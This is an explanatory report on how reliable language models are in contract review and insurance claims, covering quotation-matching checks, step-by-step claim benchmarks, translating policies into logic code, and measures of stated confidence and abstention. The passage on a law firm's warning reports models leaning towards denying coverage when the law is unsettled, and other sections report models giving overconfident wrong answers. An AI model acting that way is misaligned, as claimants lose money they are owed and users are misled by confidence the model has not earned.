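A second precaution is to require a word-for-word quotation with every answer and have ordinary software search the document for it, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. If the software can't find the quotation, it sends the answer to a person.

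Lawyers alter quotations in accepted ways, and *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) sets out rules for checking these quotations. A capital letter in square brackets, for instance, marks a change from the original, so the software should leave that word out of the search. An ellipsis may stand only for omitted text, and the words on either side must still match. But the omitted words might include "except" or "not", so banning ellipses is safer in contract review.

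*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser version for extracted values. The software looks for an exact match, then for a similar string, and also checks whether the value is near the expected label, such as "Amount Due". Similar matches help with poorly scanned pages but are risky for figures, because an 80-character sentence with one wrong digit is still about 99% identical to the original. The authors work for a company that sells such a system and illustrate it with invented figures rather than a test.

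Requiring quotations doesn't seem to make models less likely to report that an answer is missing. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared a method that forces exact quotations with another method, and the two recognised unanswerable questions about equally well. With Llama 3.1, both were right 83% of the time.

An invented contract shows the limits of matching a question to similar wording in a document. Section 9.2 of a 2023 software agreement lets either party end it on 60 days' written notice. An amendment signed in 2025 raises the period to 90 days, and section 12.4 charges a customer who leaves early three months' fees. The customer wants to leave on 31 December and asks for the last day to give notice and the cost of leaving. The correct answer, 2 October and three months' fees, depends on the amendment and section 12.4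 as well as section 9.2.

| Error in the answer | Quotation supplied | Result of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Invents a right to leave without notice | A sentence that is nowhere in the file | Caught |
| Gives the notice period as 30 days | Section 9.2 with the number changed | Caught, if the match must be exact |
| Omits the fee | The amendment, quoted correctly | Missed |
| Relies on the old period and gives 1 November | Section 9.2, quoted correctly | Missed |
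| Miscounts the 90 days and gives 12 October | The amendment, quoted correctly | Missed |

Matching a quote against the file confirms only that the words are there, and the last three answers all quote real words. The old notice period is especially misleading because section 9.2 of the original agreement still reads exactly as quoted.

Tekin tested an older extraction model that can only copy passages from a contract, so everything it returns would pass a quotation check. It still wrongly returned at least one passage for 45% of the questions that had no answer. Tekin had set it to find as many relevant clauses as possible, which partly explains the high rate.

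The same thing happens with single values. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) studied AI agents filling in the settings of software tools and found that just over half of the made-up values also appeared somewhere in the conversation. A figure such as $5,000 may occur many times in a contract, so the quotation should include the words that show what the figure refers to.

Other checks can prevent some of the remaining errors. Requiring the model to answer a list of standard questions, each with either a quotation or "not stated", makes it harder to omit the fee. Software can calculate the deadline once the model has extracted the notice period and the end date. For the amendment, someone has to establish before the review starts which documents are in force.

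### Shorter inputs

Since accuracy falls as the input gets longer, a firm with 100 leases will usually get better answers by asking about them one at a time than by loading them all together. Ordinary software can then count the answers or add up the rents, which avoids the kind of question where accuracy fell most in Roig's tests. This takes more requests, and the total will still include any invented answers.

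Software that divides documents for a model should keep legally related ones together. If it separates the 2023 agreement from its 2025 amendment to save space, even a model that makes no reading errors will give the wrong deadline, 1 November. A reply of "not stated" also depends on the selection of documents, because the missing clause may be in a schedule that nobody supplied.

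## Insurance claims: from policy wording to payout

A contract reviewer is often done after finding the right clause, but an insurance claim takes several more steps. Someone has to establish what happened, decide whether the policy covers it, check the exclusions and their exceptions, and calculate the payout. A model can make a mistake at any of these steps, and the claimant may see only the final figure.

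### A test that marks every step

*InsClaimBench*, a test that researchers at Fudan University and Nanjing University published in October 2026, scores the steps separately. It contains 3,780 claims in auto, property and health insurance. Claims experts and language models split policy terms and insurance law into single rules that are either true or false of a claim, such as whether the event fell within the policy's waiting period. The test has 86,656 of these rule judgments, about 23 per claim.

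The experts also wrote formulas that combine the rules into three broader judgments. The first, eligibility, is whether the contract and the claimant qualify. The second, event and causation, covers what happened and what caused the loss. The third applies the coverage terms and exclusions. The insurer pays only if the claim passes all three, and another formula calculates the payout.

In one worked example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of it, and other compensation covers another 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000. The arithmetic is easy, but a model that overlooked the other compensation would calculate 17,000.

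GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the claim files to fit the rules, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance. They then tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol itself:

| Model | Single rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Decision to pay or refuse right | Decision and amount both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 36.9% | 80.1% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.6% | 32.0% | 79.3% | 73.2% |
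| Qwen3.8 Flash | 91.9% | 26.4% | 76.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.5% | 15.0% | 74.2% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89.3% | 14.7% | 80.2% | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87.1% | 26.5% | 77.5% | 69.2% |

An amount counted as right if it was within one yuan or 0.01% of the correct figure, whichever was larger. Correctly refusing a claim counted as a correct amount of zero, so the last column includes claims that needed no calculation.

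Four claims experts judged about a tenth of the material without seeing the answers. They got 97% of the decisions and 96% of the amounts right, which suggests the claims were clear enough for a competent person to decide. The comparison with the models somewhat favors the experts, because they had the text of the rules throughout, while the models had to make the payout decision from the claim file without it.

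Every model did worst on medical claims, getting 65% to 74% of decisions right. Kimi K2.6 got 87% right on auto claims but 70% on medical ones, so a health insurer would learn little from its overall score.

Of the three broader judgments, every model did worst on event and causation, scoring 70% to 76%, while the experts did best on it, scoring 98%. Eligibility errors were more damaging for GPT-5.6 Sol, however. Its final decision was wrong 63% of the time when it misjudged eligibility, compared with 42% when it misjudged event and causation.

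None of the six models is a specialist insurance model, and specialist training may help. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Insurance LLM Achieving Verifiable Domain Mastery and Hallucination Control*, describe a model that the Chinese company Ant Group trained for insurance. It scored 90.1 on a broad insurance test, against 82.5 for the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1. But Ant Group also built the test. The test draws on sources such as professional exams and regulations, and it doesn't follow claims through to a payout.

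### Why reliability falls along the chain

Suppose a model judges each rule correctly 99% of the time, and its errors on different rules are independent. It would then get all 23 rules in a claim right about 79% of the time (0.99^23). To get every rule right in 98% of claims, it would need to judge each rule correctly about 99.9% of the time.

This figure is only an approximation because real errors aren't independent. At 99% accuracy, a model makes 23 errors per hundred claims on average. The number of error-free claims could then range from 77, if each error fell in a different claim, to 99, if they all fell in the same one.

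In *InsClaimBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were spread across claims almost as if they were independent, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's were concentrated in fewer claims. Given its accuracy on single rules, GPT-5.6 Sol would get every rule right in 35% of claims if its errors were independent, and it did so in 37%. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the expected figure was about 4% and the actual figure was 27%. The experts were slightly less accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol on single rules but got every rule right in 92% of their claims, so their errors must have been concentrated in the other 8%.

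Errors cluster for at least two reasons. A model that misreads the date of an accident may misapply every rule that depends on that date. A model may also misapply the same rule in one claim after another. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged one property rule, on whether an exclusion applied to an expense, in 44% of the claims where the rule came up. An insurer could find and fix repeated errors like these much more easily than the same number of scattered ones.

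A wrong rule judgment doesn't always change the outcome. If a claim fails for two reasons and the model finds only one, it will still correctly refuse the claim. If an accident falls within a waiting period that doesn't apply to accidents, a model that misses the waiting period will correctly pay the claim. In 48% to 67% of all claims, the models made the right decision despite getting at least one rule wrong. A wrong reason in the refusal letter may still harm the customer, because any appeal will probably address that reason.

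Less often, in 2% to 5% of claims, a model got every rule right and still made the wrong decision. This was possible because the researchers asked for the rule judgments, the three broader judgments and the decision in separate requests, and didn't show the model its earlier answers. The test therefore measures how consistent a model's separate answers are, not how errors would spread through a product that passes each answer to the next step.

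The claim files are also tidier than real ones, which may have missing pages or witnesses who contradict each other, so accuracy on real files could well be lower.

### Changing one fact

A model can judge a claim correctly just by assuming it is typical. To test for this, the researchers made altered versions of each original claim. They changed the facts behind a selected rule so that the rule's answer reversed, and left unrelated facts alone. This gave 3,405 pairs of original and altered claims. The models judged each claim separately, with no hint that one was an altered copy of the other.

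When the change to a claim reversed the answer to a rule, the models got both the original and the altered version right 69% to 84% of the time. When it reversed one of the three broader judgments, they got both right only 51% to 69% of the time. When a model made the broader judgment correctly on the original claim, it still got the altered version wrong 29% to 40% of the time.

When the correct answer stayed the same, the models' rule judgments also stayed the same in 93% to 97% of cases, so random variation can't explain most of the failures. If the models tended to default to the usual answer, for example that no exclusion applies, that would produce this pattern, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

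The amounts were unreliable too. Even in pairs where a model got the original amount right and judged all the changed rules correctly in both files, it got the amount for the altered claim wrong in 9% to 19% of those pairs.

A model could also reach the correct amount while getting a broader judgment wrong. For each model, there were between 111 and 147 pairs in which the amount correctly stayed the same although at least one broader judgment should have changed. In 27% to 68% of these pairs, depending on the model, a judgment that should have changed was wrong. An insurer that checks only the final payment would miss these errors.

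Insurers can run a similar test on their own closed claims by changing one decisive fact, such as the date cover began, and checking whether the model's answer changes as it should.

### Translating a policy into rules

Another approach is to have the model translate the policy into a computer program that decides the claims. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, tried this with a simplified hospital cash policy from the insurer Chubb. They wrote nine questions about whether the policy would cover a claim and first put them directly to seven models, ten times each. The models could reply only "yes", "no" or "I do not know".

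Five of the models got seven of the nine questions right in every trial and missed the same two each time. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 81% and OpenAI's o1-preview 88%. One of the difficult questions was about a police officer who went to hospital after his son bit him on the ankle. The policy excludes injuries arising from police service, but it covered this one because it had nothing to do with his work.

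The other question was about someone who punched himself in the face to impress his friends. Kant and colleagues count this as not covered, because the policy pays only for sickness or accidental injury. Their answer is reasonable but open to argument, because the policy doesn't define "accidental" and a person can throw a punch on purpose without intending to end up in hospital. The instructions also told the models to assume that all conditions not mentioned in the question were satisfied, which may have made them more likely to answer that the claim was covered.

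The five models repeated both errors each time, so asking them again would have made their wrong answers look more trustworthy.

The researchers then asked the models to translate the policy into Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. Two of the policy's exclusions might look like this in simplified form:

```
excluded(Claim) :- cause(Claim, skydiving).
excluded(Claim) :- age(Claim, Age), Age >= 80.
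```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". Separate lines are alternatives, so the program excludes a claim if either line applies. Given the facts of a claim, Prolog works out whether the policy covers it, and anyone who can read the rules can see why.

Without further help, six of the seven models did worse this way than when they answered directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 78% to 73% and Llama 3.1 405B from 78% to 41%, while o1-preview stayed about the same at 89%. GPT-4o got eight of the nine claims right in one trial but only one in another. The programs often didn't run, and the researchers had to work out by hand what the code implied.

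DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the policy's skydiving and age exclusions with "and" instead of "or". Under that reading, the policy would exclude skydivers only if they were at least 80, so it would cover a 30-year-old who broke a leg skydiving. The policy's awkward drafting may have contributed to the error, since it puts the age limit at the end of a list of activities that cause injuries.

In a third version, the researchers gave four models a list of the facts that every claim would state, such as the reason for going to hospital. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini each wrote five programs, and all 15 programs decided the nine claims correctly. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 73%, partly because one of its programs was missing a bracket. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the models no longer had to translate the claims themselves, and turning "punched my own face" into a fact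 that the program can use involves making much of the decision.

Longer policies were harder for the models, as Kant and colleagues found when they repeated the guided version with two fertility benefits from a real student health plan. o1's programs were right 95% of the time for one benefit and 87% for the other, while GPT-4o's were right 56% and 37% of the time. One of GPT-4o's programs left out a rule that women aged 39 and over need a hormone test from the previous six months. These models are now obsolete and current ones write code much better, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

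*From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal, 2026) describes a system in which models write rules for health plans without a list of facts prepared by people. The paper reports a 44% cut in the cost of running the model and a 4.5% improvement in F1, a score that penalises both missed and false findings. A human reviewer still makes every coverage decision.

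### What formal rules settle and what they leave open

A program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts. It doesn't skip an exception halfway through a long file or miscount the months since a policy began. Reviewers can also correct a rule for all future claims with a single change, such as replacing "and" with "or".

An error in translating a policy rule into code also affects every claim the rule applies to, and it may be hard to see. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on turning descriptions of software into formal conditions. The models could produce conditions that looked right but were wrong, and automatically generated tests caught some that human-written tests had missed. For an insurance policy, similar tests would include claims just inside and just outside each limit, such as claims for patients aged 79 and 80.

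Forcing the model to write valid code doesn't prevent such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a study of rules about who may use which computer files, did this and found that the remaining errors were misreadings. A check that compared the rules with the original sentences caught 26 of 31 errors, most of which the researchers had planted. In the five it missed, the rule dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording.

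A formal translation of a contract can still be worth having if people have checked it carefully. In *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis*, Mridul, Kapa and Seneviratne (2026) wrote 58 situations and asked which of ten simplified life-insurance contracts covered each one. For example, a suicide 13 months after the policy began is covered by a contract that excludes suicide for 12 months but not by one that excludes it for 24. They compared language models that read the contracts with a program that searched a formal version of them. The language models could approximate the right answers but were less reliable when the answer depended on the exact scope of a contract or needed a particular clause to justify it. The researchers prepared the formal version and the test together, which probably gave the program an advantage.

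Some policy wording is ambiguous, so there is no single correct way to translate it into a program. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) describes test cases built around uncertain terms, including a car policy that covers accessories "while in or on the car". A program needs a definite rule for an accessory that someone has removed to clean, so whoever writes the rule has to choose one.

*Thomson* (2026) describes 138 insurance questions from the LegalBench collection, for which researchers had asked members of the public whether a policy covered a claim. Where the public disagreed strongly, the correct answer is "it's ambiguous". An insurer, however, has to pay or refuse the claim. Courts generally read ambiguous policy terms in favour of coverage, according to the law firm McGuireWoods, so a program that refuses every unclear claim would often get the law wrong.

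### Getting the facts out of the file

A program also needs the facts of each claim, which may be scattered across medical records, adjusters' notes and phone transcripts. With funding from the Casualty Actuarial Society, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues built a system to extract them (*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, 2026). A model reads each document separately and records values such as the severity of the injury, along with the evidence for each value. A second step combines the documents and, when they conflict, gives some more weight than others. For instance, a settlement note has a weight of 1.0 and a phone transcript 0.45.

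Two pharmacists rated the results for 20 synthetic workers' compensation claims, giving average scores of 4.01 and 4.22 out of 5. The scores measure how strongly the reviewers agreed with statements about the quality of the output, not the percentage of values that were correct. The reviewers differed by two points or more on 38 of 200 ratings. About 60% of these disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major.

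The model also gave a confidence score with each value. Experts agreed with more than 95% of the values scored above 0.85 and with about 85% of those scored between 0.70 and 0.85. These results are encouraging, but 20 claims are too few to rely on, and a language model had written the documents. Real files contain bad scans, handwriting and unexplained abbreviations. Lieberthal and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards can't fully prevent a value that is wrong but fits the rest of the claim.

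Even simple lookups can fail at the first step, which is identifying the customer. *Introducing Axlerod* (2026) tested a chatbot that answers insurance agents' questions from a database of active policies. The chatbot answered 1,118 of 1,200 questions correctly, or 93%. It was right 99% of the time about a customer's billing plan but only 81% of the time when it had to find a customer's policy number, mostly because many customers had common names. If the chatbot picks the wrong customer, it can read the policy correctly and still give the wrong answer.

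Finding a clause is also different from deciding whether it is good enough. Naveen Karakavalasa, a manager at the insurer Tokio Marine's North American services company, makes this point in an opinion article for PropertyCasualty360. An extraction tool may correctly report that a sports club has a liability waiver when nobody has signed it, and a reader could assume that the club is protected. Karakavalasa gives no error rates.

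### Who notices a wrong answer

If a model wrongly classifies a loss as covered, the insurer pays money it doesn't owe. The payment appears in the insurer's accounts, and the insurer has a financial reason to look for such mistakes. If the model wrongly classifies a loss as not covered, the customer doesn't receive money they are owed and often doesn't know about the mistake.

McGuireWoods, a law firm that represents policyholders, warns that businesses are asking ChatGPT whether their insurance covers a loss, accepting a plausible "no", and never filing a claim. It recommends that anyone who gets such an answer consult experienced coverage lawyers, a service it sells. The firm offers no data on how often businesses drop valid claims, and the hallucination rates it quotes for legal research tools are the Stanford figures from 2024.

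The firm also argues that models lean towards "no coverage" because they hedge when the law is unsettled. The evidence here doesn't settle this. *InsClaimBench* combines wrong payments and wrong refusals in its accuracy figures. In the Chubb experiment, the two questions that most models missed were the police officer's valid claim, which they refused, and the self-inflicted punch, which they accepted.

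The argument about visibility is stronger, and it doesn't depend on which error is more common. A customer who receives a wrong refusal has to suspect a mistake, find the relevant wording and argue the case. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025), which deals with appeals against health insurers, describes writing the appeal letter as intensive. Many people with valid claims will probably give up before they get that far.

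Judging a tool by successful appeals can make it look much more accurate than it is. Suppose an insurer's model refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and five of those 100 customers appeal and win. The insurer will see an error rate of 0.5% among its refusals, when the true rate is 10%. If it adjusts the model to reduce the errors it can see, it will mostly prevent overpayments and may cause more wrong refusals.

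The unequal costs are a reason for insurers to require more certainty before refusing a claim than they would if they counted only their own losses. Regulators have begun to issue guidance on insurers' use of AI, but insurers can also measure the problem themselves by having people review a random sample of refused claims, including those that nobody appealed. This won't find the cases McGuireWoods describes, in which a business trusts a chatbot's "no" and never files a claim, because the insurer has no refusal to check.

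## ConfidenceBench and the measurement of calibration

ConfidenceBench, a test published in July 2026, measures how reliable a model's stated confidence is. An insurer can't have people recheck every claim that a model denies. If the model's stated confidence were reliable, reviewers could start with the denials where it was lowest.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The first author wrote all the questions without AI help, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

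The questions fall into four categories of 50. The first requires working out what happens in a physical scene, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over. The second consists of calculations in which one rounding slip leads to a plausible wrong option. The third requires recalling exact words from famous books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. The fourth has answers that are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

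The models had to give an answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 for the probability that it was right. The instructions explained that 25 meant a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the questions three times. A volunteer also answered them once, with internet access and one minute per question. When a model refused or gave an unreadable reply, the researchers counted it as a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping those questions would have made models that refuse the hard ones look better.

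### Four measures

In the formulas below, p is the stated probability as a fraction, so 95% is 0.95. The result y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the two:

```
Brier score = average of (p − y)²
```

Lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds only 0.0025 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one at 95% adds 0.9025. The score also rewards honesty. If an answer really has a probability q of being right, the expected score for stating p is:

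```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
```

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so a model can't expect to gain by overstating or understating its confidence. The second term remains even when the model reports its confidence honestly, because it reflects how uncertain the answer is. For someone who guesses among four options and always says 25%, this term is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues use as their baseline.

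The calibration gap shows the direction of the error. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence:

```
Calibration gap = average p − share of answers that are right
```

Overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces this problem by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and comparing confidence with accuracy in each one:

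```
ECE = sum over bins of
      (share of all answers in the bin) × |average p in the bin − share right in the bin|
```

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the bins begin and end, and errors can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a bin holds 50 answers at 91% confidence, all of them right, and 50 at 99%, of which 45 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the higher-confidence answers were less accurate.

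AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

```
AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)
```

Perfect sorting gives 1, and scores that are no help in sorting give 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to have the higher scores.

### Three reviewers with the same accuracy

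Suppose three reviewers each answer 100 questions about contract clauses, and each gets 80 right. Reviewer A is 95% sure of every answer, and reviewer B is 80% sure of every answer. Reviewer C is 99% sure of 60 answers, all of which are right, and 50% sure of the other 40, half of which are right.

| Reviewer | Brier score | Calibration gap | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1825 | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
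| B | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | −0.006 | 0.006 | 0.875 |

A's Brier score is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) / 100 = 0.1825. C's AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. All of C's wrong answers are at 50% confidence. Three quarters of its right answers are at 99% and the rest are at 50%, so its AUROC is 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875.

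B's perfect calibration doesn't help a supervisor decide which answers to check. A supervisor with time to recheck 40 answers would find about 8 of B's 20 errors by picking at random. With C, the supervisor would find all 20 errors by rechecking the answers C gave with 50% confidence.

Subtracting 15 points from each of A's scores gives B's scores, but no such adjustment to A's or B's scores can produce C's, because they contain no information about which answers are doubtful.

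Training can have the same limited effect on a language model. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave maths questions to three small open models in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. All three models' stated confidence clustered at a few high values, even for wrong answers, and was below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

The researchers then trained one of the models with a reward based on the Brier score. Its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise, so it now resembled B more than C. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of questions than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Both calibration and discrimination improved when the researchers first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence.

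### What ConfidenceBench found

The table shows six of the 15 models and the volunteer. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each would have received if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, as reviewer B does.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.18 |
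| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.14 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.096 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.198 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.25 |

Five of the 15 models had Brier scores above 0.1875, which is worse than guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. They answered far more questions correctly than a random guesser would, but they lost that advantage by reporting too much confidence in their wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have scored about as well if it had reported 69% confidence in every answer.

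ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. They give that title to Claude Opus 4.6, though the two had the same Brier score to three decimals. A version of ECE that avoids bins separates them more clearly, with 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By ordinary ECE, GPT-5 Standard was slightly better than either and the volunteer was better still, so the winner depends on the measure.

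Models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered about 69% of the questions correctly, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's calibration error was twice as large.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst scores, even though it was newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. Nearly all its confidence ratings were either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. Within each family and generation, larger models had lower Brier scores than smaller ones. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

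The stronger models were underconfident on the unknowable questions. They usually gave a confidence of 25% but were right much more often than that, perhaps because some wrong options were less plausible than others. In document review, this error leads to some unnecessary checking, which is fairly harmless.

### How far the results carry over

None of the 200 questions comes with a document, so the scores don't show whether a model is less confident when it has misread a lease. The paper also doesn't report AUROC, the measure a claims manager would need most. One volunteer can't represent people in general, let alone trained reviewers.

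The set also has only 200 questions, so an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about six points either way. All the questions come from one author. The three runs show how much a model's answers vary on these questions, but not how well it would do on a different set.

Multiple choice probably makes models look better calibrated than they are when they write their own answers. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models factual questions, first with no options and then with the right answer listed among three wrong ones. On the hardest set, listing the options raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35% to 73% and cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.45 to 0.04. It also declined to answer almost no questions, down from 8%. On the easiest set, however, its ECE rose slightly. These models are now old, but the comparison is a good reason not to apply multiple-choice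 results to a tool that writes free text, such as one an adjuster asks for a deductible without listing possible figures.

### Scoring a longer answer

A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong, but a paragraph about an insurance policy can be both. Suppose a tool writes: "The policy covers the burst pipe, subject to a $2,500 deductible, and the vacancy exclusion likely does not apply." The deductible for water damage is actually $5,000. A grader can split the sentence into separate claims:

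| Claim | Confidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers the burst pipe | 95% | Right |
| The deductible is $2,500 | 55% | Wrong |
| The vacancy exclusion does not apply | "likely", taken as 75% | Right |

The average confidence of 75% is of little use to the adjuster, who can see from the separate scores that the deductible is the first thing to check. Once each claim has a probability and a grade, all four measures can be calculated as before.

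When graders split an answer into claims and score each one, a tool can raise its average by adding obvious claims, such as that the document is a homeowner's policy. Graders should therefore score only claims that matter to the decision. They also need a list of points that a complete answer must contain, because they can't mark a claim about a notice deadline wrong if the tool never mentions the deadline.

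Graders also need a rule for hedged answers. Whether or not an answer is hedged, Chhikara counts it as right if it contains the key information and no contradiction, and as wrong if it contains a factual error. Vague answers with no errors count as not attempted. This rule is simple, but it treats "the exclusion likely applies" and "the exclusion certainly applies" alike. Another option is to convert each hedge into a number, as in the table. People disagree about how sure "likely" sounds, so a firm should set the conversion before anyone sees the results.

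In legal work, a hedge can also be part of the claim. "A court would likely find the clause ambiguous" is a prediction about a court, and it may be the best answer available. A grader should compare it with experienced lawyers' views of the clause rather than mark it down for lacking certainty.

Splitting a partly right answer into separate claims is usually better than awarding it half a mark. An answer with the right clause and the wrong deadline becomes one right claim and one wrong one, and the scores show which of them the tool had low confidence in. If a single mistake makes the whole answer unusable, as in a refusal letter, the firm should also record how many answers had no errors.

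*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates much of this. One model answers the question, and a second splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. A checker assesses each claim, and the system turns the result into a score, which can also reflect how often the claim recurs when the first model answers again. The system then adjusts the scores to match the accuracy observed on a separate set of examples.

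On ordinary trivia questions answered by GPT-4o, the claim-level method was better calibrated than a standard adjustment of whole-answer scores, with an ECE of 0.006 compared with 0.096. But it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.62 compared with 0.77.

The method did much worse on questions built around common misconceptions. Its ECE for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for the standard adjustment, and its AUROC was 0.37. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o accepting false premises, with the scores reflecting its mistaken confidence.

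Their figures don't quite fit that explanation. ECE has no sign, so 0.412 could also mean too little confidence. The researchers also report the average error rate among the remaining answers as the least confident ones are removed, and for GPT-4o this was only 0.002. That suggests nearly all the answers counted as right, in which case the confidence scores were too low. Reporting the calibration gap would have settled the question.

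The study used older models and general knowledge questions, so it is more useful for describing the method than for predicting how well claim scores would work on an insurance policy.

### What newer models do when they are unsure

Every model in ConfidenceBench now has a successor. For newer models, much of the evidence concerns abstention.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, is the main public comparison. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law. The models answer from memory. The main result is a net score from −100 to 100:

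```
Net score = % of questions right − % of questions wrong
```

The test does not penalize a model for declining to answer. It also has a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. This is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 95% of questions right, gets 4% wrong and declines 1% therefore has a hallucination rate of 80%, although it makes few errors.

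In November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis launched a revised version in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. In its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Scores from the two versions aren't strictly comparable, but the change of questions can't explain such a large gain, since it lowered most models' scores.

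The leading models reach their net scores in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, or about 69% of those it didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11%, which, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

Leaving aside partial answers, about one in four of Fable 5.1's answers was wrong, compared with one in 14 of Gemini 4 Carbon's. For a user who can't check the answers, Gemini 4 Carbon would be the safer choice by a wider margin than the net scores suggest. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, Fable 5.1's score would fall to about 2 and Gemini 4 Carbon's to about 45.

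A low hallucination rate alone isn't enough either. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate in the new version, 4%, but it isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. In the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost every question.

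Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports in its system card of 1 September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, also tended to answer more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

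Google's models, by contrast, seem to have improved. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for that model on the original questions, compared with 4% and 11% for the two Gemini 4 models. The questions have changed and the models are of different kinds, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it is fairly clear that there was one.

Buyers have to keep checking because the models change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*), and that model isn't among the leaders Artificial Analysis names.

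AA-Omniscience doesn't measure calibration because it records whether a model answers but not how confident it is. The models also answer from memory, so the results don't show how often they would invent a clause when given the contract.

### Measuring calibration on a firm's own documents

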